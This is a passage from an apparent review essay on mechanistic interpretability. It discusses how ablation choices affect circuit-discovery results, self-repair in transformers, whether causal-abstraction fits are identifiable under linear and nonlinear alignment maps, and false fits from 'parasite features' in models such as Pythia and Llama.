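Chen and colleagues' main results depend on setting removed edges to zero. Wang and colleagues had instead replaced each activation with its average over similar sentences containing three unrelated names, because zero is an arbitrary value. Later components may rely on the average output of an earlier one as a kind of constant, and zeroing removes that along with any information about the names. Another option is resampling, which inserts the value from a different input, as an interchange intervention does. According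 to *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024), averaging and resampling delete what varies between prompts and keep what is constant, while zeroing can push the network far outside its normal states.

Neurons can matter for a task without carrying the information that distinguishes one answer from another. In a small experiment in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Ömer Tekin Yavuz asked Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model, for the capitals of ten countries, with two options per question. Zeroing twelve selected neurons reduced the right answer's lead over the wrong one by 27%, while zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. The same twelve neurons also mattered on ten new questions. These results meet the usual standards for a mechanism that recalls capitals, but replacing the neurons' values with those from other capital questions had no effect.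 Their activations hardly changed from question to question, so they can't have been carrying the name of the city. Zeroing them had removed a constant that the model needs for any of these answers.

Zeroing, on the other hand, tests whether a circuit works alone. If removed components keep their average values, much of the network still contributes, and the circuit may not work without that contribution. This is why DiscoGP zeroes everything outside the circuit.

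Chen and colleagues repeated their comparison with three other search methods: EAP, ACDC and Edge Pruning. EAP estimates the importance of every edge and keeps the highest-ranked ones. Its circuits changed when the researchers changed only the names in the prompts, but they also did the task rather poorly. The results for ACDC and Edge Pruning give a better idea of how much depends on zeroing. ACDC goes backwards through the network and drops each edge whose removal changes the output by less than a threshold. The researchers varied only the order in which it visits the heads within a layer. Edge Pruning learns which edges to keep by gradient descent, from random starting points. The results for the indirect object task were:

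| Search | Removed edges carry | Circuit is meant to preserve | Average edges | Edges in every run, as a share of all edges used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | Values from another input | All output probabilities | 353 | 29% |
| ACDC | Zero | All output probabilities | 2,195 | 4% |
| Edge Pruning | Values from another input | All output probabilities | 499 | 29% |
| Edge Pruning | Values from another input | The right answer only | 320 | 5% |

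The share depends on the number of runs, so the safest comparisons are between rows for the same method. With ACDC, switching from resampling to zeroing makes the circuits six times as large and reduces the common share from 29% to 4%. With Edge Pruning, the share drops similarly without zeroing when the circuit only has to get the name right, rather than also reproduce the model's probabilities for every other word. So zeroing exaggerates the disagreement between circuits but isn't its only source. Even in the rows with the most agreement, about 70% of the edges that appear in some circuit are missing from at least one other.

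### Coexisting circuits and backups

A network might contain two routes that both compute the answer in every ordinary run, or one working route and a spare that does nothing until the working route is damaged. Wang and colleagues found spare attention heads, which they call backup name movers. These heads don't normally move the right name to the output, but start to when the researchers knock out the regular name movers. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) describes the same behaviour in whole attention layers, where removing one layer causes another to compensate.

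Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured this compensation, or self-repair, for single heads on ordinary text. If a head adds 0.5 to the score of the correct next word, but replacing its output with its value from another input lowers the score by only 0.2, the rest of the network has made up for 0.3. They found self-repair in models of several families and sizes, though it was usually partial and varied greatly from word to word. Perhaps 30% of it requires no spare component, because a transformer rescales the residual stream to a standard size before computing its output, so removing one contribution amplifies the others.

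Chen and colleagues maintain that their circuits are "already present and active during standard model operation", unlike backups that act only after damage. Their main test doesn't establish this, because it runs each circuit with about 96% of the network's edges set to zero, and a backup would also act under those conditions. To show that two circuits coexist, researchers would have to measure what each contributes while the network is intact, and then disable them separately and together.

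*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* distinguishes three reasons why repeated searches may return different circuits. The search may be unstable, several minimal subgraphs may pass the test, or the network may have several independent pathways. The paper's experiments support the first two explanations, but neither they nor Chen and colleagues' experiments establish the third.

### Every subset of twelve neurons

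Yavuz's second experiment avoids unstable searches by testing every possibility within a small group. It follows a demonstration by the interpretability company Goodfire, in which removing 18 neurons from a larger Qwen model changed its answer to a riddle about *The Lion King* from "Scar" to "Simba". Yavuz asked three smaller models two-step questions, such as who killed the father of the film's main character, which requires getting from the film to Simba and then from Simba to Scar.

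For each question, Yavuz selected twelve neurons and replaced their values at the last word of the prompt with those from a simpler question, which asked who the main character is. In most cases, the model then ranked the intermediate answer, "Simba", above the final one. Replacing the values of twelve random neurons never had this effect. Yavuz also tested all 4,096 subsets of the twelve selected neurons.

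| | Qwen3-1.7B | Llama-3.2-1B | Gemma-3-1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions on which all twelve flip the preference | 10 of 11 | 10 of 11 | 8 of 10 |
| Smallest subset that flips it, *Lion King* question | 4 | 8 | 7 |
| Smallest subset that flips it, range over questions | 1–6 | 1–8 | 1–7 |
| Flipped questions with two disjoint subsets that each suffice | 3 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 7 of 8 |
| Median effect of all twelve, as a multiple of the final answer's lead | 1.52 | 1.89 | 1.82 |

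The full group is therefore rarely necessary, and often two subsets with no neuron in common can each change the answer. This doesn't necessarily mean that the model contains two mechanisms. The neurons' effects roughly add up, though a subset's effect is on average somewhat smaller than the sum of its members' effects, so a group that can overcome the final answer's lead by a wide margin can often be split into two parts that are each just strong enough. Qwen3-1.7B, the model with the smallest median effect, also has the fewest disjoint pairs.

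This would also explain why disjoint subsets seem to be more common when the model is less confident, since a small lead takes fewer neurons to overcome. Across all three models, disjoint subsets existed for 13 of the 15 questions on which the final answer's lead was below 4, but for only 4 of the 13 on which it was larger. Yavuz chose the cut-off of 4 after seeing the results for Qwen3-1.7B, and so calls this finding exploratory. The experiment is good evidence against calling any particular set of neurons *the* cause of an answer, but weaker evidence that rival circuits exist.

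### Different edges, same computation?

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* tests whether circuits with different edges can still carry out the same computation. Bayat Makou and colleagues used a copying task in which the model reads six words, then ten unrelated words, then the first five of the six again, and has to supply the sixth. They varied how common the words were in the training text and extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models. In the largest model, which has 1.4 billion parameters, circuits for different word frequencies overlapped by 37% on average. Circuits from repeated searches at the same frequency overlapped only slightly more, at 38%.

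The edges that vary with word frequency seem to be largely interchangeable parts of one copying process. The researchers added the edges found at only one frequency to the edges common to all conditions and measured the gain in accuracy. If the added edges served a special mechanism for words of that frequency, they should help mainly with those words, but the gain on other frequencies was 81% to 97% as large. Edges that appeared in at least three of the five conditions recovered 99% or more of the missing accuracy in every model except the smallest.

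A test that finds no difference is informative only if it could have found one. To check this, the researchers trained small transformers to either copy from the prompt or look up the answer in a memorized table, depending on a cue at the start of the prompt. In six of these models, a separate test confirmed that the two rules relied on different components. The circuits for the two rules in those models overlapped by only 21%, and the edges specific to one rule were of no use for the other. The method can therefore detect two mechanisms when they exist, at least in small models built for the purpose.

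Another piece of evidence is less persuasive than it looks. The researchers swapped activations between prompts with common and rare words, and in the four larger models the output matched the source prompt's answer at least 94% of the time. These figures are for the layer where the swap worked best, which was late in every model and the last layer in some. By then the model may already have computed the answer, so the swap could succeed even if the earlier steps differed.

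These findings suggest that some of the rival circuits compute the same thing with different wiring, but nobody has shown this for the circuits that Chen and colleagues found. Even where it is true, there is still more than one circuit, and Méloux and colleagues' definition counts two placements of the same algorithm as incompatible explanations.

In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) extracted a separate circuit for each of 1,000 examples of six tasks in five language models, keeping the top 10% of components by estimated importance. When the components were whole heads and MLPs, a median of 89% of an example's circuit consisted of components that recurred in at least half of the examples, which seems at first to favour one circuit per task. For circuits made of individual neurons, the figure was only 4%.

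However, the stable circuits weren't specific to their tasks. Disabling a task's own circuit reduced accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than disabling other tasks' circuits. For neuron circuits, the difference was 29.4 points. Li and Subramani came to the same conclusions when they repeated these experiments with average values in place of zeros. Much of the stability seems to come from components that the model needs for almost everything. In Llama-3.2-3B, all six tasks' circuits shared 17 components, 14 of them MLPs.

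The circuits also depended on how the researchers estimated importance. Two standard methods applied to the same task gave circuits of heads and MLPs that overlapped by 23% on average, while one of those methods applied to two different tasks gave circuits that overlapped by 56%.

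## Can any algorithm be fitted to any network?

The searches described so far limited the candidates in advance by matching variables to whole neurons, keeping or removing whole edges, or rotating a layer's activations. The definition of causal abstraction doesn't impose these limits. It allows an alignment map to be any invertible recoding of a layer, in which states and codes correspond one to one. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) considers maps with no further restriction. It proves that, under five assumptions, any algorithm for a task fits perfectly, with an IIA of 1, to any network that solves the task, however the network really works.

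### A false fit, built by hand

The small AND network used earlier to illustrate rotations shows how this happens. It outputs true if its hidden neurons h1 and h2 add up to more than 1.8. A roundabout algorithm for AND uses a variable V, which is 1 if the two inputs are equal and 0 if they differ, and outputs true if both V and the first input are 1. This algorithm is correct on all four input combinations, but the network has no step that compares the two inputs.

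No rotation makes this algorithm fit. Suppose the base is 10 and the source is 00. The source has V = 1 and the base has a first input of 1, so the algorithm predicts true. In the network, the source leaves both hidden neurons at 0, so after any rotation the swap sets one coordinate of the base's state, (0.94, 0.34), to 0. That state has a length of 1, and the swap can't lengthen it. The coordinates of a vector no longer than 1 add up to at most 1.42, so the output stays false.

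An unrestricted map can do better:

1. Run the network on the inputs 00, 01, 10 and 11. The hidden states are (0, 0), (−0.34, 0.94), (0.94, 0.34) and (0.60, 1.28), which are all different.
2. Number the inputs from 1 to 4, and recode each state as its number written twice: (1, 1), (2, 2), (3, 3) and (4, 4). Let the first coordinate stand for V and the second for everything else. V is 1 if the first coordinate is 1 or 4, and 0 if it is 2 or 3.
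3. Swap V in the new code. With 10 as the base and 00 as the source, (3, 3) becomes (1, 3). No input produces this code, because its two numbers disagree. Nothing so far determines which activations it stands for.
4. Choose activations that give the output the algorithm predicts. Here that is true, so let (1, 3) stand for h1 = 3 and h2 = 0, which add up to more than 1.8. Do the same for the other eleven mixed codes, without using any activations twice.

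The table shows one way to do this. Each cell gives the activations (h1, h2) after the swap and the network's output.

| Base | V from 00 | V from 01 | V from 10 | V from 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | (0, 0): false | (−1, 0): false | (−2, 0): false | (−3, 0): false |
| 01 | (−4, 0): false | (−0.34, 0.94): false | (−5, 0): false | (−6, 0): false |
| 10 | (3, 0): true | (−7, 0): false | (0.94, 0.34): false | (4, 0): true |
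| 11 | (5, 0): true | (−8, 0): false | (−9, 0): false | (0.60, 1.28): true |

On the diagonal, base and source are the same input, so the network is in one of its normal states. The other twelve cells contain activations that no input produces. All sixteen outputs match the algorithm's, so the IIA is 1. The map must also assign codes to all the other points in the plane, but any one-to-one pairing will do, since no swap reaches them.

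The network contributes very little to this fit. It has a different activation for each of the four inputs, and it has activations that lead to each output. The person filling in the table computes "V and the first input" for every swap and then picks activations to match. The same procedure would work for a different algorithm with one variable, using different table entries.

### From four inputs to infinitely many

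The general proof follows the same plan. A language model has infinitely many possible inputs, but they are countable, meaning they can be listed one after another in an endless list. The swaps between them are also countable. A single real-valued coordinate has uncountably many possible values, so there are always enough to give each state a code in which every coordinate on its own identifies the state.

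The map also needs enough activations to assign to the mixed codes. Suppose one state of a layer gives a certain output clearly the highest score. Small changes to the activations change the output scores only slightly, so the same output has the highest score everywhere in a small region around that state. This region contains uncountably many states, so the map can assign each mixed code its own activations that produce the right output.

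If the algorithm's variables are in several layers, the proof builds the map one layer at a time. Each layer keeps at least one coordinate that belongs to no variable. This spare coordinate carries a full record of the run so far, including any earlier swaps, so that variables in later layers can still get the right values.

### Are the assumptions realistic?

The theorem rests on five assumptions:

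1. The inputs are countable.
2. No layer loses information about the input, so different inputs always leave a layer in different states.
3. Every output is reachable from every layer. For each possible output, some state of the layer makes it the clear winner.
4. The network has room for the algorithm's variables in the right order. Each variable gets a coordinate of its own, later than those of the variables it depends on, and every layer has one to spare.
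5. The network solves the task.

The first assumption holds for text and digital images. The fourth assumption excludes only algorithms with too many variables or steps for the network, which rarely matters when explaining a large model with a short algorithm.

The fifth matters less than it seems to. It concerns ordinary runs and swaps from an input into itself, which make up the diagonal of the table. If the AND network got the input 10 wrong, the diagonal cell for 10 would also be wrong, but the twelve mixed cells could all stay correct. With many inputs, hardly any randomly drawn pairs of base and source are on the diagonal, so a network that fails the task can still have an IIA close to 1.

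The third assumption is trivial for a network that only answers true or false, but a language model chooses among tens of thousands of tokens (words and word pieces). Its last layer has far fewer dimensions than that, so in principle some tokens might never be ranked first. *Low-Rank Softmax Can Have Unargmaxable Classes in Theory but Rarely in Practice* (2022) found no such token in seven widely used language models, including GPT-2. *Lost in Backpropagation* (2026) gives a theoretical argument that the small last layer limits which probabilities a model can express, but not which token it can rank first. Both results are about the last step, while the theorem requires every output to be reachable from the earlier layers too.

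A network might well violate the second assumption by discarding information it doesn't need. Sutter and colleagues proved that transformers with random initial weights almost surely satisfy it. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) extended this result to trained transformers in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*. They showed that if training starts from random weights and runs for a finite number of steps, the probability that any two different prompts lead to the same final state is zero. They also made billions of comparisons in six language models and found no two prompts with the same state. Their proof requires smooth activation functions, which excludes ReLU, and coarse rounding can break the result. The proof also covers only states that a prompt produces, but for algorithms with variables in several layers, the theorem also needs the artificial states after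 a swap to remain distinct.

This assumption fails in the thirteen-neuron network for hierarchical equality. Its first hidden layer keeps only the differences within each pair, so it is in the same state for 0000 and 1100. Suppose an algorithm's only variable is the identity of the first object, and a swap sets that variable to 0. The algorithm predicts "same relation" for the base 0000 but the opposite for the base 1100, whose first pair becomes 0 and 1. The network can't give both answers, because it starts from the same state and receives the same replacement in both cases. No alignment map, however complex, can make this algorithm fit. So "any network" in the theorem excludes networks that actually discard information.

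Trained networks seem to compress such information without quite losing it. Sutter and colleagues ran a network trained on hierarchical equality on 1.28 million random inputs, repeated this ten times, and never found two inputs with the same hidden state. But in the third layer, the closest states were about 0.0003 apart for inputs with the same two equality values, and 0.015 apart for inputs that differed in those values.

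### Can researchers find such maps?

The theorem shows that a map exists, but not that gradient descent would find it. To test whether it would, Sutter and colleagues repeated the original DAS experiments with three kinds of map and measured IIA on new swaps. The identity map leaves the activations as they are, so each variable has to correspond to whole neurons. The linear map is essentially the rotation from DAS. The nonlinear map is a RevNet, a neural network in which every layer has an exact inverse. A RevNet with more or wider layers can learn more complicated recodings.

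The first experiments tested three algorithms on a network with three hidden layers of 16 neurons that had learned hierarchical equality almost perfectly. One algorithm computes both equalities, one computes only the left equality as a separate step, and one stores the identity of the first object. The identity map generally did worst. With the linear map, the IIA for the two equality algorithms fell substantially in the third layer, as in the original experiments. A researcher might conclude that the network has already combined the two equalities by that layer. With a ten-layer RevNet, however, the IIA was close to 1 in every layer, so it no longer gave evidence of where the computation happens.

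The researchers then applied RevNets to the same network before training, when its weights were still random. For the algorithm with both equalities, the IIA in the first layer was above 80%. As training went on, simpler maps gradually reached high scores too.

The third algorithm is the exception, as its IIA stayed around 50%, about what guessing would give, with all three kinds of map. The theorem implies that some map would make it fit, provided that the assumptions hold, so the researchers looked at the training data to see why training the RevNet hadn't produced one. When they trained it on 1.28 million swaps, the IIA on those same swaps never rose above 55%. With only 1,000 swaps, it was above 99%. The RevNet could memorize the small set but not the large one, and the compressed hidden states probably made memorizing harder. Limiting the size of the map can therefore still rule out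 an algorithm, though the result depends on that size as well as on the network.

### Networks with a known algorithm

In these experiments nobody knows for certain which algorithm the trained network uses. A less prominent experiment in the same paper avoids this problem. The task has six objects, and the answer is true if the third and fourth are equal and at least one of the other two pairs, the first and second or the fifth and sixth, is also equal. If a, b and c stand for the three equalities, there are two ways to compute this:

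- "And-Or-And" computes (a and b) and (b and c), and joins the results with "or".
- "And-Or" computes b and (a or c), and joins the results with "and".

Sutter and colleagues trained a network to use the And-Or-And algorithm. It had to solve the task and also give the right outputs when they swapped the algorithm's variables in fixed groups of neurons in the second layer. In that layer, the linear map fitted And-Or-And perfectly but reached an IIA of only about 0.75 for And-Or. With the RevNet, the two algorithms fitted almost equally well. When the researchers trained a network to use And-Or instead, the linear map fitted And-Or better, with an IIA of about 0.65 for And-Or-And, and the RevNet fitted both perfectly.

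This is stronger evidence than the result for untrained networks because it reproduces the mistake that researchers would want to avoid. They would have a working network and two sensible algorithms that both score perfectly, even though they had designed the network around only one.

### Language models that can't do the task

Sutter and colleagues ran a more realistic test on the indirect object task, using four Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. The algorithm has one variable, which records whether the first or the second name in the opening clause occurs again, and it outputs the other name. For example, a base sentence with the pattern "Anna and Tom … Tom" has the answer "Anna". If the variable's value instead comes from a sentence with the pattern "Lucy and Mark … Lucy", the algorithm predicts "Tom". The score compares only the two names in the base sentence, so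 guessing would give 50%.

Only the two larger models learned the task. Yet with a RevNet on the middle layer, the algorithm fitted untrained models of all four sizes perfectly. The trained 31M and 70M models can't do the task, but the algorithm still fitted them, though less well. The researchers suggest that late in training the states of these small models point in similar directions, making it harder for the RevNet to extract the necessary information.

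An untrained model has random weights and no method for finding the indirect object, so the map must be finding it. The middle layer still contains information about the whole sentence. A large enough RevNet can learn to compute the next name from this information, then choose activations that make the random later layers score that name higher. The map works like the AND table, except that gradient descent fills it in.

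The 410M model began to master the task after about 3,000 training steps. A RevNet with eight layers had a nearly perfect IIA from the random weights to the fully trained model. One with four layers did almost as well, apart from a dip around step 1,000. RevNets with one or two layers reached a perfect fit only as training progressed. The linear map came close only in the fully trained model, and its IIA roughly followed the model's accuracy. The test can therefore detect that training made simpler maps sufficient for a close fit.

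A low score is also hard to interpret. One RevNet's error hardly moved for thousands of steps of training on an untrained model, then suddenly dropped. The researchers also trained maps on five versions of the 410M model that had started from different random weights. They found no good map for one of the fully trained versions, even though it could do the task, probably because they hadn't tuned the map's training well enough. Someone who had stopped there might have wrongly concluded that the algorithm doesn't fit.

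### Is it only overfitting?

The trained maps also worked on new swaps, so they must have learned something that carries over to other examples, rather than just overfitting to the ones they were trained on. Sutter and colleagues accept that the map in their proof does overfit. It requires perfect information about the network and every possible swap. The AND table is pure memorization as well.

How well the fit carries over to test data depends on what is new in that data. In the main Pythia experiment, no sentence occurred in both the training and the test data, but the same names did. When the researchers tested with entirely different names, they could no longer fit the algorithm to the untrained 410M model, even with a complex map. The map had apparently learned how to handle particular names. The algorithm could still be fitted to the fully trained model, with a perfect IIA for the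 RevNet and a fairly high one for the linear map. Testing with new names therefore distinguished a model that can do the task from one that can't, which the ordinary test had not done.

This gives the reply some support but doesn't solve the problem. The stricter test involved only one algorithm, and the trained model may well do something like it. A more informative test would check whether a false algorithm fails on new names in a trained model. The experiments with equality tasks give some reason to doubt that it would. Their objects are random vectors, so practically every object in the test data is new, yet the RevNet fitted the wrong algorithm to networks built to use another. However, new vectors from the same range may be easier for a map to handle than new names, because they lie close to vectors it has already seen.

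Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem and compare it to Hilary Putnam's argument that loose standards make it trivial for a physical system to implement a computation. They still regard a fit under an unrestricted map as a minimal kind of implementation, because it gives control over the network. Someone with the AND table can make the network behave as the roundabout algorithm predicts by setting the activations listed there. But they deny that every such fit is a good explanation. In their view, a good explanation should also help predict what the system will do in new situations, and a contrived map is unlikely to do that.

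This seems right about control, but it leaves the identifiability problem unsolved. If a network implements all algorithms for a task in the minimal sense, the swaps can't show which one explains the network, so some other requirement is needed.

### The dilemma and the older debate about probes

Sutter and colleagues call the resulting problem the non-linear representation dilemma. Researchers who allow only linear maps assume that the network encodes variables linearly, and may miss the algorithm it uses if it doesn't. But if they allow any map, every algorithm fits. They could compromise on a map of moderate complexity, but more complex maps generally give a higher IIA, and there is no principled rule for deciding when a higher IIA justifies a more complex map.

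The first risk has a known example. Geiger and colleagues describe small recurrent networks (which read a sequence one item at a time) that learned to repeat a series of symbols. The networks store each symbol as a vector whose direction encodes the symbol's identity and whose order of magnitude encodes its position in the series. A linear map can't separate the two. Geiger and colleagues knew of no causal variable that a pretrained large language model stores nonlinearly, but researchers who search only with linear maps are unlikely to find one.

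A similar dispute arose over probes. A probe is a small model that researchers train to predict some property of the input, such as a word's part of speech, from a network's activations. If the probe succeeds, the activations contain information about that property. But a powerful probe may succeed by learning to compute the property or by memorizing the answers, and a simple one may miss information that is encoded in a complicated form. If no layer loses information about the input, a sufficiently powerful probe can recover every property that the input determines, even from an untrained network, so its success is not evidence of what the network has learned.

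Researchers proposed several remedies. In 2019, John Hewitt and Percy Liang suggested also training probes on arbitrary labels as a control. A probe that does about as well on these as on the real labels is probably just good at memorizing. Others measured the trade-off between a probe's accuracy and its complexity, or used the length of the shortest description of the data, to penalize complicated probes. According to Sutter and colleagues, this literature never settled the question.

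A successful swap does not necessarily show that the network uses the swapped information, because a powerful alignment map can compute the answer itself and pass it to the network in a form that produces the right output. The map has more freedom than a probe because it both reads the activations and determines which activations the network receives after the swap. Interventions seemed to give stronger evidence than probes, which show only that information is present, because a successful swap changes what the network does.

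The Pythia results suggest that a control could help here too. The eight-layer RevNet scores nearly the same on trained and untrained models, so its high score is no evidence that training produced the algorithm. The linear map's score rises with the model's ability, as one would expect if the map picked up something the model had learned. Sutter and colleagues share this intuition but say they can't justify it formally. They also note that the linear map's IIA is sometimes higher than the model's accuracy, so even this map may be learning part of the task.

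They advise deciding case by case. If there is good reason to think that a network encodes the variables linearly, researchers can use only linear maps. Otherwise, they have to examine how the score changes with the complexity of the map. However, *Parasite Features* (2026) reports that linear maps can also produce false fits, by linking causally unrelated features so that together they imitate the variable.

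## Does requiring linear maps remove false fits?

The false fits in the AND network depended on choosing activations for each swap separately. A linear map doesn't have this freedom. If it gives a variable one coordinate, every swap has the form

new state = base + [r · (source − base)] w.

The map takes the difference between source and base along a direction r and adds it back along a direction w. The same r and w must work for every pair of inputs. In a rotation, r and w are the same unit vector. A general linear map can also stretch and shear the space, so r and w can differ.

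The linear representation hypothesis also supports using linear maps. It holds that networks store features as directions, or as flat subspaces with few dimensions. Two results seemed to favour the restriction too. No rotation fits the roundabout algorithm to the AND network, and on the indirect object task the linear map's score rose as Pythia learned the task. But researchers were already arguing about false fits with linear maps in 2023.

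### The dispute over dormant pathways

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, illustrated the problem with a network that simply outputs its input x:

```
h1 = x      h2 = 0      h3 = x
y  = 0·h1 + 2·h2 + 1·h3
```

The neuron h3 carries the value. The neuron h1 is called causally disconnected because nothing downstream uses it, and h2 is called dormant because it would affect the output but is always 0. Suppose we place the input variable on the diagonal between h1 and h2. Swapping along this diagonal replaces the sum h1 + h2 and leaves the difference h1 − h2 unchanged.

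| | h1, h2, h3 | h1 + h2 | h1 − h2 | y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base, x = 1 | 1, 0, 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Source, x = 5 | 5, 0, 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Base with h1 + h2 from the source | 3, 2, 1 | 5 | 1 | 5 |

The output becomes 5 because h1 supplies the difference between the two inputs and h2 supplies the effect on the output. The network never connects h1 and h2 in an ordinary run, so the diagonal only appears to carry the input. Makelov et al. call this an interpretability illusion.

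They found a similar case in GPT-2 small on the indirect object task. They used DAS to look for a single direction that records which of the two names comes first, searching once in the layer 8 MLP (counting from 0) and once in the residual stream just after it. This MLP lies between the heads that detect the repeated name and the name movers, and Wang and colleagues had found that it contributes little. The table shows how much of the right name's lead over the wrong one each swap removed. A value above 100% means that the wrong name leads on average.

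| What the swap replaces | MLP | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The direction found by DAS | 47% | 141% |
| The same direction, minus the part that later components ignore | 14% | 128% |
| The whole activation | −8% | 124% |

In the residual stream, the three results roughly agree, so Makelov and colleagues accept that direction as genuine. In the MLP, most of the effect depends on a part of the direction that the MLP's output weights map to zero. Swapping the MLP's whole activation even slightly favors the right answer.

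Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) rejected the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They applied the same test to h3, which both sides agree carries the input in the small network. Most of h3's direction is orthogonal to the output weights (0, 2, 1), and the part that remains is (0, 0.4, 0.2). Swapping along this vector gives an output of only 1.8, so the test seems to reject the correct answer.

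However, this result depends on leaving the vector at its reduced length of 0.45. If we scale it back to length 1, as in the original test, the swap gives the hidden state (1, 1.6, 1.8) and an output of 5. Then h3 passes, but so does the diagonal, because the relevant parts of both point in the same direction in a network with one output. This test therefore can't distinguish them in a network this small.

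Wu and colleagues also argue, independently of that calculation, that inputs usually cause some variation in directions that the next layer ignores, so a genuine representation spread over many neurons may well include such directions. They add that the small network can be seen as computing x − x + x. After a 45-degree rotation of h1 and h2, one new coordinate contributes x to the output and the other contributes −x, while h3 contributes another x. Swapping either positive copy makes the output follow the source. The variable therefore has two placements with perfect IIA, and Wu and colleagues see both as facts about the network.

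Makelov and his co-authors concede that the diagonal looks as genuine as h3 in the rotated coordinates. They reply that in a real transformer such a rotation would have to mix the MLP with other components, which have different functions. They also doubt that networks often contain strong signals that cancel almost exactly. Their best evidence is a control in which they gave the MLP random weights, and DAS still found a direction there, with an even stronger effect than the original. An MLP with random weights can pass on information about the names but has no learned mechanism for using it.

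The two sides also disagree about what counts as a fit. Swapping the MLP direction changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, compared with 74.8% for the residual stream, so Wu and his co-authors regard the MLP search as a failure. But the right name's lead in log-probability can halve without changing the answer, for instance when its probability drops from 0.505 to 0.5025. The other side replies that several components share this job in GPT-2, so a component whose swap halves the lead is important even if it can't change the answer alone.

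Makelov and his co-authors had more success with facts. They found directions in GPT-2 XL that could, for example, change the model's answer for the Eiffel Tower's location to Rome. But they trained each direction on a single pair of facts, and as Wu and his co-authors point out, such a direction fits only a trivial algorithm that returns the source's answer. The dispute therefore left open whether a false fit with a linear map could score well on many new examples.

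### Joining two unrelated directions

*Parasite Features* describes a more general way to get such a fit, starting with a thought experiment in which a language model that has learned English grammar gets an extra neuron. The neuron records whether the subject of a sentence is masculine or feminine, but it has no outgoing connections, so the model behaves exactly as before. Another direction in the same layer determines whether the next verb will be singular or plural. A linear map can combine the neuron with this direction, so that swapping the gender changes the verb.

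A two-dimensional example shows how. Let g be 1 for a feminine subject and −1 for a masculine one. Let n be the value along the grammatical-number direction, so that the verb is plural if n is positive and singular if n is negative. "The woman" is then (g, n) = (1, −1) and "the man" is (−1, −1). The map recodes (g, n) as (g, n − g), and the first coordinate of the code stands for the variable V.

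| Source and base | Base in the code | After the swap | Decoded (g, n) | Verb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woman into man | (−1, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 1) | plural |
| Man into woman | (1, −2) | (−1, −2) | (−1, −3) | singular |
| Man into man | (−1, 0) | (−1, 0) | (−1, −1) | singular |
| Woman into woman | (1, −2) | (1, −2) | (1, −1) | singular |

The swap holds n − g fixed, so when g rises by 2, n also rises by 2. Gender therefore controls the verb under this swap, although nothing in the network connects gender to the verb.

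The last row doesn't match the algorithm as the researchers state it, which gives masculine subjects a singular verb and feminine subjects a plural one. The algorithm predicts a plural verb for "woman into woman", but the swap changes nothing and the verb stays singular. If the four kinds of pair were equally common, the IIA would be 0.75. In their experiment, the researchers instead trained the map to leave the verb's odds unchanged when both subjects have the same gender.

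The map in the table perfectly fits a slightly different algorithm, which outputs a plural verb only if V is feminine and the subject is masculine. In an ordinary run V always matches the subject's gender, so the algorithm always outputs a singular verb, as the network does.

The paper's theorem gives three conditions under which a linear map can join two directions in this way:

1. One direction steers the output. Beyond a threshold t on one side, the network always gives one kind of output, and beyond the same distance on the other side it always gives the other kind.
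2. Another direction separates the inputs. Those with the feature lie more than a distance d to one side of the middle, and those without it lie more than d to the other side.
3. The two groups are far enough apart compared with the spread within each group. The map multiplies differences along the separating direction by a factor k and adds them along the steering direction. Every swap between groups has to cross the threshold, and no swap within a group may do so.

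Let M be the largest distance of any ordinary state from the middle along the steering direction, m the smallest distance of any ordinary state from a threshold, and s the largest spread within a group. The third condition requires a k with 2dk > M + t and sk < m. The two directions also can't lie on the same line, but they can be at right angles, and the network doesn't have to use one to compute the other.

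For swaps within a group, the proof shows only that the output stays the same. That output matches the algorithm's prediction only if the network and the algorithm already agree on ordinary inputs, so the theorem in effect requires this agreement as a fourth condition. The gender algorithm as stated doesn't meet this condition, but an algorithm that correctly describes a task the network can do would.

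Rotations make this kind of false fit harder to produce, because they can't amplify a difference. The proof for rotations uses a direction halfway between the separating and steering directions, which passes on only half of the difference. In the example, swapping the woman into the man would then move n from −1 to 0, just short of a plural verb. But if the network stored gender as 2 and −2, the same rotation would move n to 1. The theorem for rotations requires the groups to lie further apart (d must be greater than M + t) and limits the spread within each group along both directions. These conditions are stricter, but requiring a rotation doesn't guarantee that a network violates them.

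### From gendered verbs to sums

A test of this on real models used a map only slightly more flexible than a rotation. The map rotates a layer's activations, then applies a linear map to just two of the resulting coordinates and swaps one of them. It was trained on 400 pairs of sentences to make the subject's gender control the verb in Pythia-1b, a model that handles both gender and number well. The swaps had a strong effect in many layers, stronger than swaps with a plain rotation.

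In Qwen2-1.5B, swaps using the more flexible map in the best layer typically shifted the odds between singular and plural by a factor of about 17, compared with about 8 for rotations. In GPT-2 Medium, rotations did at least as well as the more flexible map, and both shifted the odds by a factor of about 12. The researchers don't know why, but rotations may be able to find parasite features in that model too.

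Testing on new words evidently doesn't expose every false fit. New names exposed the one in an untrained Pythia model, but a false fit in Llama-3.1-8B passed a similar test. In that experiment, a map made the model's judgement of whether a sentence was positive or negative depend on whether it was about food or entertainment. The test sentences used different nouns and adjectives from the training sentences, yet swapping the topic still made the intended label about 37 times more likely relative to the other one.

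A false fit is more dangerous when the algorithm is plausible. Nobody would propose that gender determines a verb's number in English, but the schoolbook method of adding two-digit numbers is plausible. It adds the ones digits, records in a variable whether to carry a one, and adds the carry to the tens digits. The carry is 1 in 27 + 64 and 0 in 18 + 11. If the carry from the second sum replaces the carry in the first, the algorithm predicts 81 instead of 91.

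Llama-3.1-8B gets more than 99% of these sums right, but earlier work with rotations had failed to find a carry variable. Adding the linear step produced one that fitted well in layer 20. Rotations may have been too weak to find a variable that was there all along.

The researchers then set the activations along the map's two-dimensional subspace to zero. The model's accuracy on sums fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%. Doing the same to random two-dimensional subspaces left accuracy at 99.12% on average. If the model relied on the map's subspace for carrying, accuracy should have dropped much further. The researchers note that this isn't conclusive, because other components may have compensated.

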